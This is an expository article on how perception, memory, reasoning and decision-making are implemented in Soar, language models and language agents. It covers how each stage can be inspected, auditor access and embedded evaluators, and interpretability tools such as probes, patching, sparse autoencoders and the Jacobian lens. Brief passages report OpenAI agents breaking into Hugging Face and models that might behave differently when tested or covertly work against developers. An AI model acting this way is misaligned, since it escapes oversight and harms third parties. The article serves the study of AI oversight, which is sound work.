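# Perception, memory, reasoning and decision-making in AI systems, and how far each can be inspected

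## The cognitive functions and where they sit in an AI system

Cognition is how a mind takes in, keeps, works on and acts on information. Psychologists usually divide it by function. Perception turns light, sound or text into a description of what is there. Memory stores and retrieves information. Reasoning draws new conclusions from available information, and decision-making selects one course of action from several. Engineers use the same words for artificial intelligence (AI), and in a product description they might describe a language model with a camera and a customer database as perceiving, remembering, reasoning and deciding.

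The list comes from the information-processing view of the mind. Behaviourists, who dominated psychology from the 1920s to the 1950s, held that unobservable mental processes fall outside science. The psychologists who broke with them began to treat thinking as computation, with the mind as software and the brain as hardware. Ulric Neisser's book *Cognitive Psychology* followed in 1967. Computer scientists adopted this view easily because it was already based on computers. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote programs that modelled human problem solving, and Newell later called for a single architecture that would cover all of cognition.

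A cognitive function is defined by what it achieves, regardless of where it happens. A filing clerk and a spreadsheet can both serve as memory for invoices, though they have no parts in common. A *stage* is a part or period of processing that mainly carries out one function. A system can perform a function without having a stage for it, though it is easy to assume that it has one.

Reasoning can be divided further into deduction, induction and abduction. In deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Induction goes from observed cases to a rule or to new cases. Abduction goes from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Induction and abduction can both lead to false conclusions even when the premises are true.

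A hypothetical insurance assistant that handles claims for damaged parcels would use all of these functions. A customer sends a photo of a box with a crushed corner and writes that the lamp inside arrived broken. The assistant has to recognise the crushed corner (perception) and look up the policy and the customer's history (memory). The policy covers transit damage reported within 14 days, and this customer wrote on day nine, so if the damage happened in transit, the policy covers it (deduction). In the insurer's files, most boxes with a crushed corner had fallen during sorting, which suggests that boxes in this state generally have (induction). A fall would explain both the crushed corner and the broken lamp, whereas thin padding would explain only the lamp (abduction). The assistant then pays the claim, refuses it, or refers it to a person (decision). The deduction depends on whether the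 damage happened in transit, which the policy cannot establish. If the assistant is wrong about the cause, it can apply the rule correctly and still make the wrong payment.

### Soar, where the functions are separate parts

The older way to build such a system is to write down its rules. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) repeats Newell and Simon's example of a thermostat made of four rules. If the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, the thermostat turns the furnace on. If it is above 72 and the furnace is on, the thermostat turns the furnace off. Between 70 and 72, it stops. Below 32, it calls for repairs and turns on the electric heater. Computer scientists call a condition-action rule like these a production. A cognitive architecture adds several memories, a connection to sensors and motors, and a procedure for choosing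 when more than one action is possible.

Soar, under development since the early 1980s, and ACT-R are the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures. In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Laird (2022) describes an architecture as fixed infrastructure that stays the same for every task, with task-specific knowledge added to it. Soar's working memory holds the current situation, goals and intermediate results. Its procedural memory holds rules, its semantic memory holds facts, and its episodic memory stores a snapshot of the situation at the end of every decision.

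The entries in working memory are short and easy to read. The Soar manual uses a toy task with three blocks, A, B and C, on a table, where the goal is to build a tower with A on B and B on C. Each entry consists of an identifier, an attribute and a value. One entry gives the type of object B1 as "block", another gives its name as A, and a third places it on top of T1, which other entries describe as a table. A rule might propose moving one block onto another if both are on the table.

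One turn of Soar's decision cycle has five phases. In the input phase, data from the sensors and long-term memory enter working memory. In the elaboration phase, all matching rules fire in parallel until no more match. Some rules draw simple inferences, such as that a block with nothing on top is clear. Others propose operators, Soar's term for candidate actions, or add preferences among the proposals. The blocks task yields six operators at the start, one for each way of putting one block on another. In the selection phase, a fixed procedure compares the preferences and marks one operator as current. In this task the preferences leave all six open, so Soar picks one at random. In the application phase, other rules carry out the operator. If it moves B onto C, they record B's new position and delete the old one, and Soar automatically retracts the inference that C is clear. In the output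 phase, Soar sends commands to the motors, if there are any.

Soar gets stuck when no operator comes up, several tie, or no rule exists for carrying out the selected one. It then opens a substate, a separate workspace where it runs the same cycle to work out what to do, for instance by simulating each move and comparing the results. Once the substate yields a result, a mechanism called chunking traces back through the rules that fired, finds the facts the result depended on, and compiles them into a new rule. Soar therefore learns too, but the rules it learns this way are if-then rules in the same notation as the ones a programmer wrote.

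This is close to ideal for an observer. Someone who halts the program after the selection phase can read the situation, the six proposals and the chosen one in working memory. They can also tell that the pick was random, because the preferences are readable and don't rank any of the six above the others.

Close to ideal, with some reservations. The labels mean only what the programmer makes them mean: as the Soar manual points out, the program would run just the same if its author had called the blocks "chandeliers". There are also numbers behind the symbols. In Laird (2022), *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, both architectures attach an activation value to items in memory, which rises with recent and frequent use and biases what comes back from a search. The agent's own rules cannot read that value, so the agent could not report it as a reason for having recalled one fact over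 another. (ACT-R differs mainly in being tighter. Its working memory is a fixed set of slots, or buffers, each with room for one bundle of facts, and a single rule fires at a time.)

The most important reservation concerns reasoning. Neither architecture has a module for planning or language; according to Laird, complex cognition arises from many repetitions of the same small cycle. Memory and choice have identifiable places in Soar, but the three forms of inference do not. A Soar version of the insurance assistant would run all three as rules firing over working memory. Each firing is recorded, so an observer could follow each inference, but would have to work out which firings made up the abduction.

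Such architectures became less popular in AI for reasons that have little to do with legibility. Sumers and colleagues give two reasons: the architectures work only in domains that logical predicates can describe, and they need many rules written in advance. Laird himself rates Soar "partial" on using natural language and "no" on common-sense knowledge. Soar is poorly suited to interpreting a photo of a crushed box and an angry email.

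### What happens inside a language model

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes only the probability of each possible next piece, or token, written P(next token | all tokens so far). Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. For each entry, the model stores a vector called an embedding, a list of numbers that is several thousand long in a large model. The word "lamp" gets the same embedding in every sentence, so the embedding doesn't yet reflect context. The model adds information about word order either to the embedding or inside the attention step.

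From then on each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and it passes through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. A typical layer does two things, and in both cases it adds its result to what is already there:

- x ← x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)
- x ← x + MLP(x)

Because layers add, whatever an early layer writes stays available to later ones, unless a later layer cancels it out.

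Attention moves information between positions. Each position multiplies its vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The score between the current position and an earlier one is the dot product of the current query with the earlier key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the result is the weighted sum of the values. If there were only three positions to draw on, "broken", "parcel" and "lamp", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and most of the information reaching the current position would come from "broken". A layer runs many of these operations in parallel, each with its own matrices. The name comes from psychology, but the operation is a weighted average, so the name is not evidence that the cognitive function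 of attention is located here.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a learned matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to the result, and multiplies by a second learned matrix to return the vector to its original length.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For "The lamp arrived broken because the parcel was", the token "dropped" might get a probability of 0.4 and "wet" 0.1. Software samples one token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again for the next one, so a long answer takes thousands of runs. To process a photo, an image encoder can cut it into patches and turn each patch into a vector of the same length as a token's vector, which is then placed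 in the sequence with the tokens.

The weights are the entries of the matrices, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. The activations are all the values the network computes for a particular input. The weights start out random. A training algorithm then goes through an enormous amount of text, making small adjustments to the weights so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. Further training favours answers that people or automatic checks rate as good. Engineers choose the number of layers and the length of the vectors, but not which layer recognises a crushed corner or where the knowledge of what a 14-day limit means is stored.

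Language models still resemble the older systems. Sumers and colleagues describe a language model as a probabilistic production system. A production rewrites one string into another, and the model rewrites a prompt X into X followed by a continuation Y, with probability P(Y | X). Unlike in the older systems, nobody wrote the model's productions or can list them.

### The loop around the model

A language model on its own keeps nothing from one call to the next and cannot issue a payment. A language agent is ordinary software that runs the model in a loop with stored memory and tools. Sumers and colleagues describe such agents in terms taken largely from Soar.

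Working memory here is a data structure that persists between calls to the model. The software builds each prompt from part of it, calls the model, and parses the output into new entries. Episodic memory holds records of earlier runs, and semantic memory holds facts. Procedural memory takes two very different forms, the agent's code and the model's weights. The agent's external actions include talking to a customer or calling a payment system. Its three internal actions are retrieval, which reads from long-term memory into working memory; reasoning, which uses the model to write new text into working memory; and learning, which writes to long-term memory.

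A decision cycle connects these functions. The agent proposes one or more actions, evaluates them, selects one, executes it, and starts again with whatever it observes. Real agents often skip steps. In the survey by Sumers and colleagues, SayCan, a kitchen robot system, scores a fixed list of 551 skills and picks the highest-scoring one. ReAct, a simple agent for web pages and text games, writes a piece of reasoning and then a single action, with no evaluation step. Tree of Thoughts, a puzzle solver, proposes, evaluates and selects, and can backtrack. Most agents in 2023 proposed an action and executed it without evaluating it first.

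In the insurance assistant, one cycle might retrieve the policy text and the customer's earlier claims, call the model to describe the photo, and call it again to weigh the possible causes. The model then proposes "pay" and "refer", and another call scores them. Before execution, a line of code sends every claim above €1,000 to a person, whatever the scores. Sumers and colleagues would count the claims database as part of the assistant's memory if only the assistant can write to it, and as part of the environment if other people can change it without notice. By that test, if the insurer's staff edit the same records, the assistant is perceiving the customer's history rather than remembering it, even though the lookup is the same in both cases.

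The labels on agent software can also be misleading. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compares ten older architectures with eight general agent frameworks and 42 more specialised systems, and finds that a "memory" component may be a saved checkpoint, an event log, a searchable store, the active context or a library of executable skills. A checkpoint stores the state of a run but does not determine what the agent should do after a failure. In Soar, a specific kind of failure opens a protected workspace, and the solution becomes a new rule. The paper finds parts of this process in separate research systems, but does not find all of it in any one of them. Its ratings are provisional and come from a single coder, so the exact scores should not carry much weight, but the point about labels does not depend on them.

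| Function | Soar | Language agent | Inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Input phase, spatial-visual module | Code that captions a photo or passes it to the model | Image encoder and layers |
| Memory | Working, procedural, semantic and episodic stores | Databases, logs, the prompt | Weights, and activations over the context |
| Reasoning | Rules firing over working memory | Text the model writes between actions | Computation across layers |
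| Decision | Fixed procedure that compares preferences | Code that selects among the model's proposals | Probabilities for the next token |
| Origin | Designed parts, partly learned contents | Some parts designed, some learned | Learned within a designed frame |

The bottom row matters most to an observer. A stage is inspectable when someone with stated access can read its content, show that the content affected the outcome, and estimate what the reading misses. Soar's design provides much of this, but in the agent it varies from part to part. The €1,000 threshold is a line of code that an auditor can read, test and find in the log. The inference from a crushed corner to a fall happens inside the model, where no engineer set aside a place for it, and experiments are needed to find out whether training made one.

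## What it takes to call a stage inspectable

Suppose the insurance assistant refuses the claim for the broken lamp and the customer complains. The insurer could publish the assistant's code and the name of the model behind it, which would be transparency in the everyday sense of disclosing information. It could also tell her that poor packing broke the lamp and that the policy doesn't cover poor packing. Most work on explainability aims to give people a reason like this. The reason is faithful if the packing in fact led the assistant to refuse. Interpretability takes more work because it means finding out which computations turned the photo, the email and the customer's history into a refusal. Researchers often use these terms interchangeably, but an insurer can disclose everything it has and still be unable to explain the refusal.

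Inspectability is narrower, since it applies to one stage at a time and to a particular observer. Its definition breaks down into four questions:

1. Can the observer read the content of the stage?
2. Does that content affect the outcome?
3. What does the reading miss?
4. What access does the observer need?

This test is only a working tool for comparing very different systems, and no standards body or research group has adopted it.

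The assistant guessed that thin padding broke the lamp. A researcher might read this guess from the model's activations, or find it in a note the assistant wrote between two calls. To test whether the guess affected the decision, she replaces "thin padding" with "a fall", changes nothing else, and reruns the decision. If the assistant now pays, the guess made a difference. She also needs a control, such as changing the lamp's colour, because a system that changes its answer after any edit would pass this test for the wrong reason.

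The third question is easy to skip. Suppose the researcher writes 200 test claims that state the cause outright, so the model almost certainly registers it, and her method finds the cause in 170 of them. It misses 15%, and the true miss rate for such claims is probably between 10% and 20%. Even if the method had missed none, she could only say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1.5% (three divided by the number of trials). Neither estimate covers kinds of content she didn't test.

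The test includes the fourth question because a researcher who has the model's weights may be able to inspect a stage that a customer cannot. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people use "opacity" both for a property of an AI system and for the situation of the humans trying to understand it. The test uses the second meaning.

### Transparent in which sense

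Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates transparency ("how does the model work?") from post-hoc explanation ("what else can the model tell me?"). He describes three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can grasp the whole of it, and decomposable if each part has its own explanation. The third level, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training algorithm, though *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses the term for understanding the procedure by which a model produces its output. Inspectability is closest to decomposability, but also requires that the part made a difference in the case at hand.

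In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2022) draws a different distinction, between knowing the algorithm (functional transparency), knowing how code realises the algorithm (structural transparency) and knowing how that code ran on particular hardware and data (run transparency). The code that runs a transformer language model can fit in a few hundred lines, so a programmer can have nearly complete structural transparency while knowing little about the algorithm that training has put into the weights. Run transparency is easy to forget. If the upload software shrank the customer's photo until the crushed corner disappeared, studying the model would not reveal why the assistant missed the damage, but a log of that run might.

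The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for describing any information-processing system. The computational level describes what the system achieves, such as deciding whether a report came within 14 days of delivery. The level of representation and algorithm describes how it does so. For example, it might convert both dates into day counts and subtract, or step through a calendar. The level of implementation describes the transistors or neurons that carry this out. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) applies these levels to opaque computing systems and argues that different people need answers at different levels. A customer may only want to know what the system computes and why, while an engineer repairing a fault needs to know where in the network to intervene.

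Different levels also call for different experiments. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) pairs the computational level with behavioural methods, the algorithmic level with methods such as decoding, and the implementation level with measuring and manipulating units and circuits. Reading a stage's content is mostly algorithmic-level work. Behavioural tests alone can show that the assistant applies the 14-day rule correctly, but not which of the two procedures it follows.

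### Three hard cases

Published weights that nobody understands are the easiest of the hard cases. Anyone can download such a model and see every number in it. But as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues, Marr's levels then apply only trivially. Without some interpretation, an observer can say only that the embedding vectors are the representations and the whole run of the network is the algorithm. The model therefore fails the first question despite the observer's full access. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford make a similar complaint about accountability in general, that people sometimes treat seeing a system as equivalent to knowing how it works. Publication still helps, because if someone invents a better way of reading activations, the stage could become inspectable without any further disclosure.

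A plausible explanation can also be false. Suppose the letter gives the packing as the reason for the refusal, but the assistant refused because the customer had made three earlier claims. Being able to read the letter doesn't justify answering "yes" to the first question, because the letter is only a text about the decision stage. An auditor can detect the false explanation by applying the second question. If she changes the packing, the assistant still refuses, but if she deletes the earlier claims, it pays. Experiments are needed to tell whether the reasoning that models write before answering is any more faithful than such a letter.

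The last case is a description that is true but too long for anyone to follow. A model with 70 billion weights performs roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations for each token. A complete list of them would be accurate, but reading it at one operation per second would take over 4,000 years. A description can be too long even when each step is simple. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* notes that a very large number of simple rules also prevents a person from working out a model's decision in their head. But the test doesn't require anyone to understand the whole system. A Soar program with 100,000 rules might fire only 20 of them in one decision, which is few enough for an auditor to read.

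Where no such short log exists, someone has to condense the record and may introduce errors. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated, but they had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The transcripts themselves were perfectly legible. For records of this size, an answer to the third question has to include the errors made in summarising them.

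### What each level of access permits

| Access level | What the observer can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Vary the input and compare the answers | The content of any internal stage |
| Written reasoning and logs | Read notes, tool calls and retrieved records, and edit them if the developer allows reruns | Whatever the system never wrote down |
| Weights and activations | Read and change internal states, or retrain the model | The developer's training data and decisions, unless it shares them |

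Someone who can see only a model's outputs can still learn a good deal by changing its inputs. If deleting the earlier claims turns the refusal into a payment, those claims affected the decision. But this result doesn't show whether the model treated them as evidence of fraud or as evidence that the customer buys fragile lamps.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need access to a model's weights and activations, not just its outputs. This access lets auditors search for failures more efficiently, study the mechanisms behind them and fine-tune the model to see what it is capable of. Efficient search matters because random testing can easily miss rare failures. If one input in a million triggers a bad behaviour, an auditor who tries 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of seeing it. Casper and colleagues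 also want auditors to see material outside the model, such as training methods, data and the developer's own test results.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends output-only access as the necessary minimum for an audit. Such access gives concrete evidence about the actual system, works whatever the system is made of, makes tests easy to repeat, and carries fewer risks than stronger access. The paper leaves open when an audit needs more than the minimum, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Its claim that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice is too strong, because they cover only the inputs the auditor tried, and a model that can detect testing may behave differently outside a test.

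The more serious objection to deep access concerns security and trade secrets. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as training information, is commercially sensitive. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI also worried that evaluators might carry secrets to a rival. Casper and colleagues argue that technical, physical and legal safeguards can keep such risks small. For example, an auditor can work on the developer's premises and machines, so that the weights never leave the building. This protects fairly well against theft but does little to resolve the problem of what to publish because, as one of Reuters' sources observed, the information a lab guards as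 intellectual property can be the same information someone needs to judge a model's risk.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Until recently, most outside evaluators of the leading models worked at the first two levels. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 through a programming interface, with access to the model's raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning it writes before an answer. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the account before METR could publish it.

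In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to placing evaluators inside the company and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Neither pledge settled the terms. Reuters' sources said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic disputed that this described all its talks.

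Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was Accenture, a consultancy. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess, but Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

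The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is closer to the pledge. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, subject to redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model architecture. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

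METR has already published work under both the old and the new terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw far more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Deeper access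 let the evaluators see more evidence, but the public still has to trust METR for much of the assessment.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with tighter terms. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in a single large training run. Apollo will spend four months studying whether models could covertly work against their developers. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Only Goodfire has the announced task of analysing model internals, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will work for six weeks from early December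 with raw chains of thought and at least one internal-only model, about which it may publish no results. It says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messaging and that Apollo's assessors can speak freely only with pre-approved staff. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's former technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, whom the company had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly withdrawing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The pilots are a real improvement on access through a programming interface, but on the published terms Korbak is right that they fall short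 of the September promise.

Inspectors with full access would still need sound methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. She wants the evidence itself made public, since a field can't develop safety standards from judgments it can't examine. METR's November assessment lends her some support. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain about it. Outsiders could not see that evidence, so they could not suggest better interpretations.

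## How internal states are read and tested

A researcher with the insurance assistant's weights can record every activation the model computes while processing a claim. The recording contains a few thousand unlabelled numbers for each token at each layer. Identifying the crushed corner in these numbers and testing whether it affected the payment are separate tasks, and many tools are good at only one.

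### Linear probes

The simplest reading tool is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. To build one for transit damage, the researcher runs 2,000 labelled claims through the model and records the activation h at one layer for each claim. She then fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for claims with transit damage and negative for the rest, and tests the probe on claims she held back. A weighted sum is a very simple computation, so if it separates the held-back claims well, the model must already have computed most of what is needed to tell them apart.

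The simplicity of linear probes is an advantage. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) notes that linear tools presumably have less capacity to invent information than a tool that is itself a language model. But a linear probe may miss information that the model stores non-linearly, and it finds only the property that somebody labelled.

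A probe can also detect something that only correlates with its target. Suppose most of the damaged boxes in the training photos were on one depot's blue conveyor belt. The probe may have learned to detect the belt instead of the damage, and it would still pass its test if the held-back photos came from the same depot. Photos of undamaged boxes on the blue belt would expose the mistake. Even a probe that detects real damage shows only that the information is decodable, meaning that someone can extract it from the activation. The model could still decide the claim without using it.

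### Activation patching

A researcher can test whether a model uses the information in its activations by changing them. In activation patching, she prepares two claims that differ only in the cause of the damage, say a fall in one and thin padding in the other. The model pays the first and refuses the second. She saves the activation at one layer and token in the first run, puts it in the same place in the second run, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If the model now pays, the difference between the two activations at that point was enough to change the decision. Repeating this at other layers and tokens shows where the difference matters. Two related interventions are steering, which adds a direction to the activation, and ablation, which removes one.

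A successful patch at a late layer can mislead because that layer may already contain the finished decision. In that case, the patch copies "pay" from one run to the other and does not show how the model treated the cause of the damage. A failed patch is also ambiguous because later layers may use copies of the same information from other token positions.

### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

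Probes and patches depend on someone guessing in advance what the model might represent. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

- h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector and each f is the strength of one direction. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises non-zero strengths, so for any one activation nearly all the strengths are zero. Each direction is a candidate feature. To interpret it, researchers collect the texts on which its strength is highest, and if these all describe damaged packaging, they label it "damaged packaging". The label is a guess based on extreme examples, and the direction may respond to something broader at lower strengths. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that the dictionary can have unpredictable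 gaps.

An attribution graph links features into a network that runs from the input to a particular output. It estimates each feature's contribution using gradients, which measure how much a small change in one quantity changes another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to explain an odd result from Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model was still reading the question, and it outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" at the tool's output. The model had apparently worked out the answer before it called the tool. Such a graph can contain only features that the autoencoder found, and its arrows are estimates, so a causal intervention is still the better test of any explanation it suggests.

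Researchers disagree about how much sparse autoencoders help in practice. In a test by Bricken and colleagues, an automated auditor had to find a motive that other researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same documents that had planted the motive, but failed with one trained on text that excluded them. The tool may therefore have been mainly a complicated way to search the training data. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, has a milder view. He calls sparse autoencoders useful but limited and flawed in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of expert reviews that Anthropic invited.

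### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

A model already has a way of turning vectors into words, namely the final step that produces its next-token probabilities. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies that step early:

- softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

In this formula, h_l is the residual stream at layer l, norm is the model's last normalisation step, and W_U is the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The formula produces a ranked list of tokens for any layer. The method assumes that a concept has the same direction in the middle of the network as at the end. This assumption works fairly well in late layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises earlier work that found that readings from early layers are unreliable and biased towards certain tokens, and that the method fails entirely on some models, such as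 BLOOM and OPT.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces the assumption with a measurement. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask how the final layer would change if someone nudged the activation at layer l. The Jacobian is the matrix that holds the answer: each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit of change in one number of the earlier vector. The lens uses an average of many such matrices:

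- J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t]

E stands for an average over the position t of the nudge, over every position t′ from there onwards, and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text. To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's normal final step:

- softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

If J_l were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens again.

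Averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a concept's general effect on what the model says with effects specific to that prompt. For example, a nudge towards the concept of thin padding might raise the probability of "refuse" in a claim letter and "wrap" in a packing guide. Across many contexts, though, it should keep raising the probability of "padding" somewhere in the text that follows. The average preserves this shared effect and dilutes the others. Including later positions also matters, because a model may represent a concept long before it would write the word. Nanda attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to these later positions.

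*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that, even after averaging, the lens's vector for a token is the direction in which a small change to the activation raises that token's score fastest, averaged over contexts. This holds because the average of many slopes is the slope of the average. However, *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that a Jacobian is accurate only near the point where it was computed, while the lens applies an average from many points to an entire activation. A reading is therefore an approximation, and its accuracy on a given prompt needs to be tested.

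The tuned lens, an older alternative, trains a correction for each layer to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer early and omit the intermediate steps, which researchers usually want to see.

### Swapping one concept for another

At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector, which is a row of the matrix W_U J_l. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so some combination of these vectors could probably reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to points that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce with non-negative weights. The J-space part of an activation never accounts for more than 10% of its variance.

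The vectors can be used to edit an activation as well as to read it. Suppose the model has settled on soccer and a researcher wants to replace it with rugby. She measures how much of each vector the activation contains, calls the two amounts c_s and c_r, exchanges them, and writes the result back:

- h_new = h + (c_r − c_s) v_soccer + (c_s − c_r) v_rugby

If the amounts were 5 for soccer and 1 for rugby, the swap makes them 1 and 5. It leaves everything perpendicular to both vectors unchanged, so it is a much narrower edit than a patch that replaces the whole activation. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. When they made the swap at every token position, the model answered "Rugby".

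They then used swaps to separate what a probe can decode from what the model uses. For each concept, they sent the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting concept vector into a combination of up to 16 J-lens vectors, the J-space part, and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of only 6–7% of the variance, so it was about a quarter as long as the whole vector. The remainder holds most of what distinguishes the concept from the others, so a probe should be able to decode the concept from it.

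Next they repeated the naming test in 14 categories, such as countries and animals:

| Swap along | Target among the model's top five outputs |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% of trials |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

All the changes were the same size, so a smaller change cannot explain the 5%. When Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values throughout the network, the remainder's effect fell to zero. This suggests that its small influence came from later layers converting it back into J-space content. A probe trained on the remainder could therefore identify the concept correctly from information that the model's answer barely depends on.

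Part of this gap arises because the method selects J-lens vectors for their effect on the model's words, and the test counts words. A second experiment makes the result harder to dismiss. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the "lightning" vector while it read the prompt. The model did not write "lightning" until the point in its reply where it had to say what it had detected. The vector evidently makes a concept available for the model to name when the context calls for it, rather than just pushing the model constantly towards one word.

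Researchers testing whether a stage's content affects the outcome also have to specify which outcome they mean. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the J-lens vector for Spanish with the one for French. The model then answered "Bonjour" when asked for the word for "hello" in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Language information outside the swapped vectors was apparently enough for it to do so.

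### How far to trust the J-lens

The basic lens can output only concepts that fit in a single token, so "transit damage" would appear as separate words, if at all. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes a method that generates candidate phrases, derives a direction for each from its text, and scores that direction against the activation.

Nanda expects the lens to miss important content and to produce many false positives, some from the method and some from people misreading the word lists. He expects more trouble with interventions than with readings. Intervening with a noisy vector removes only part of a concept, and pushing harder to remove the rest also adds more noise. In longer answers, suppressing a word's vector may just stop the model from writing that word, which changes whatever follows. He recommends the lens more for generating hypotheses than for confirming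 them.

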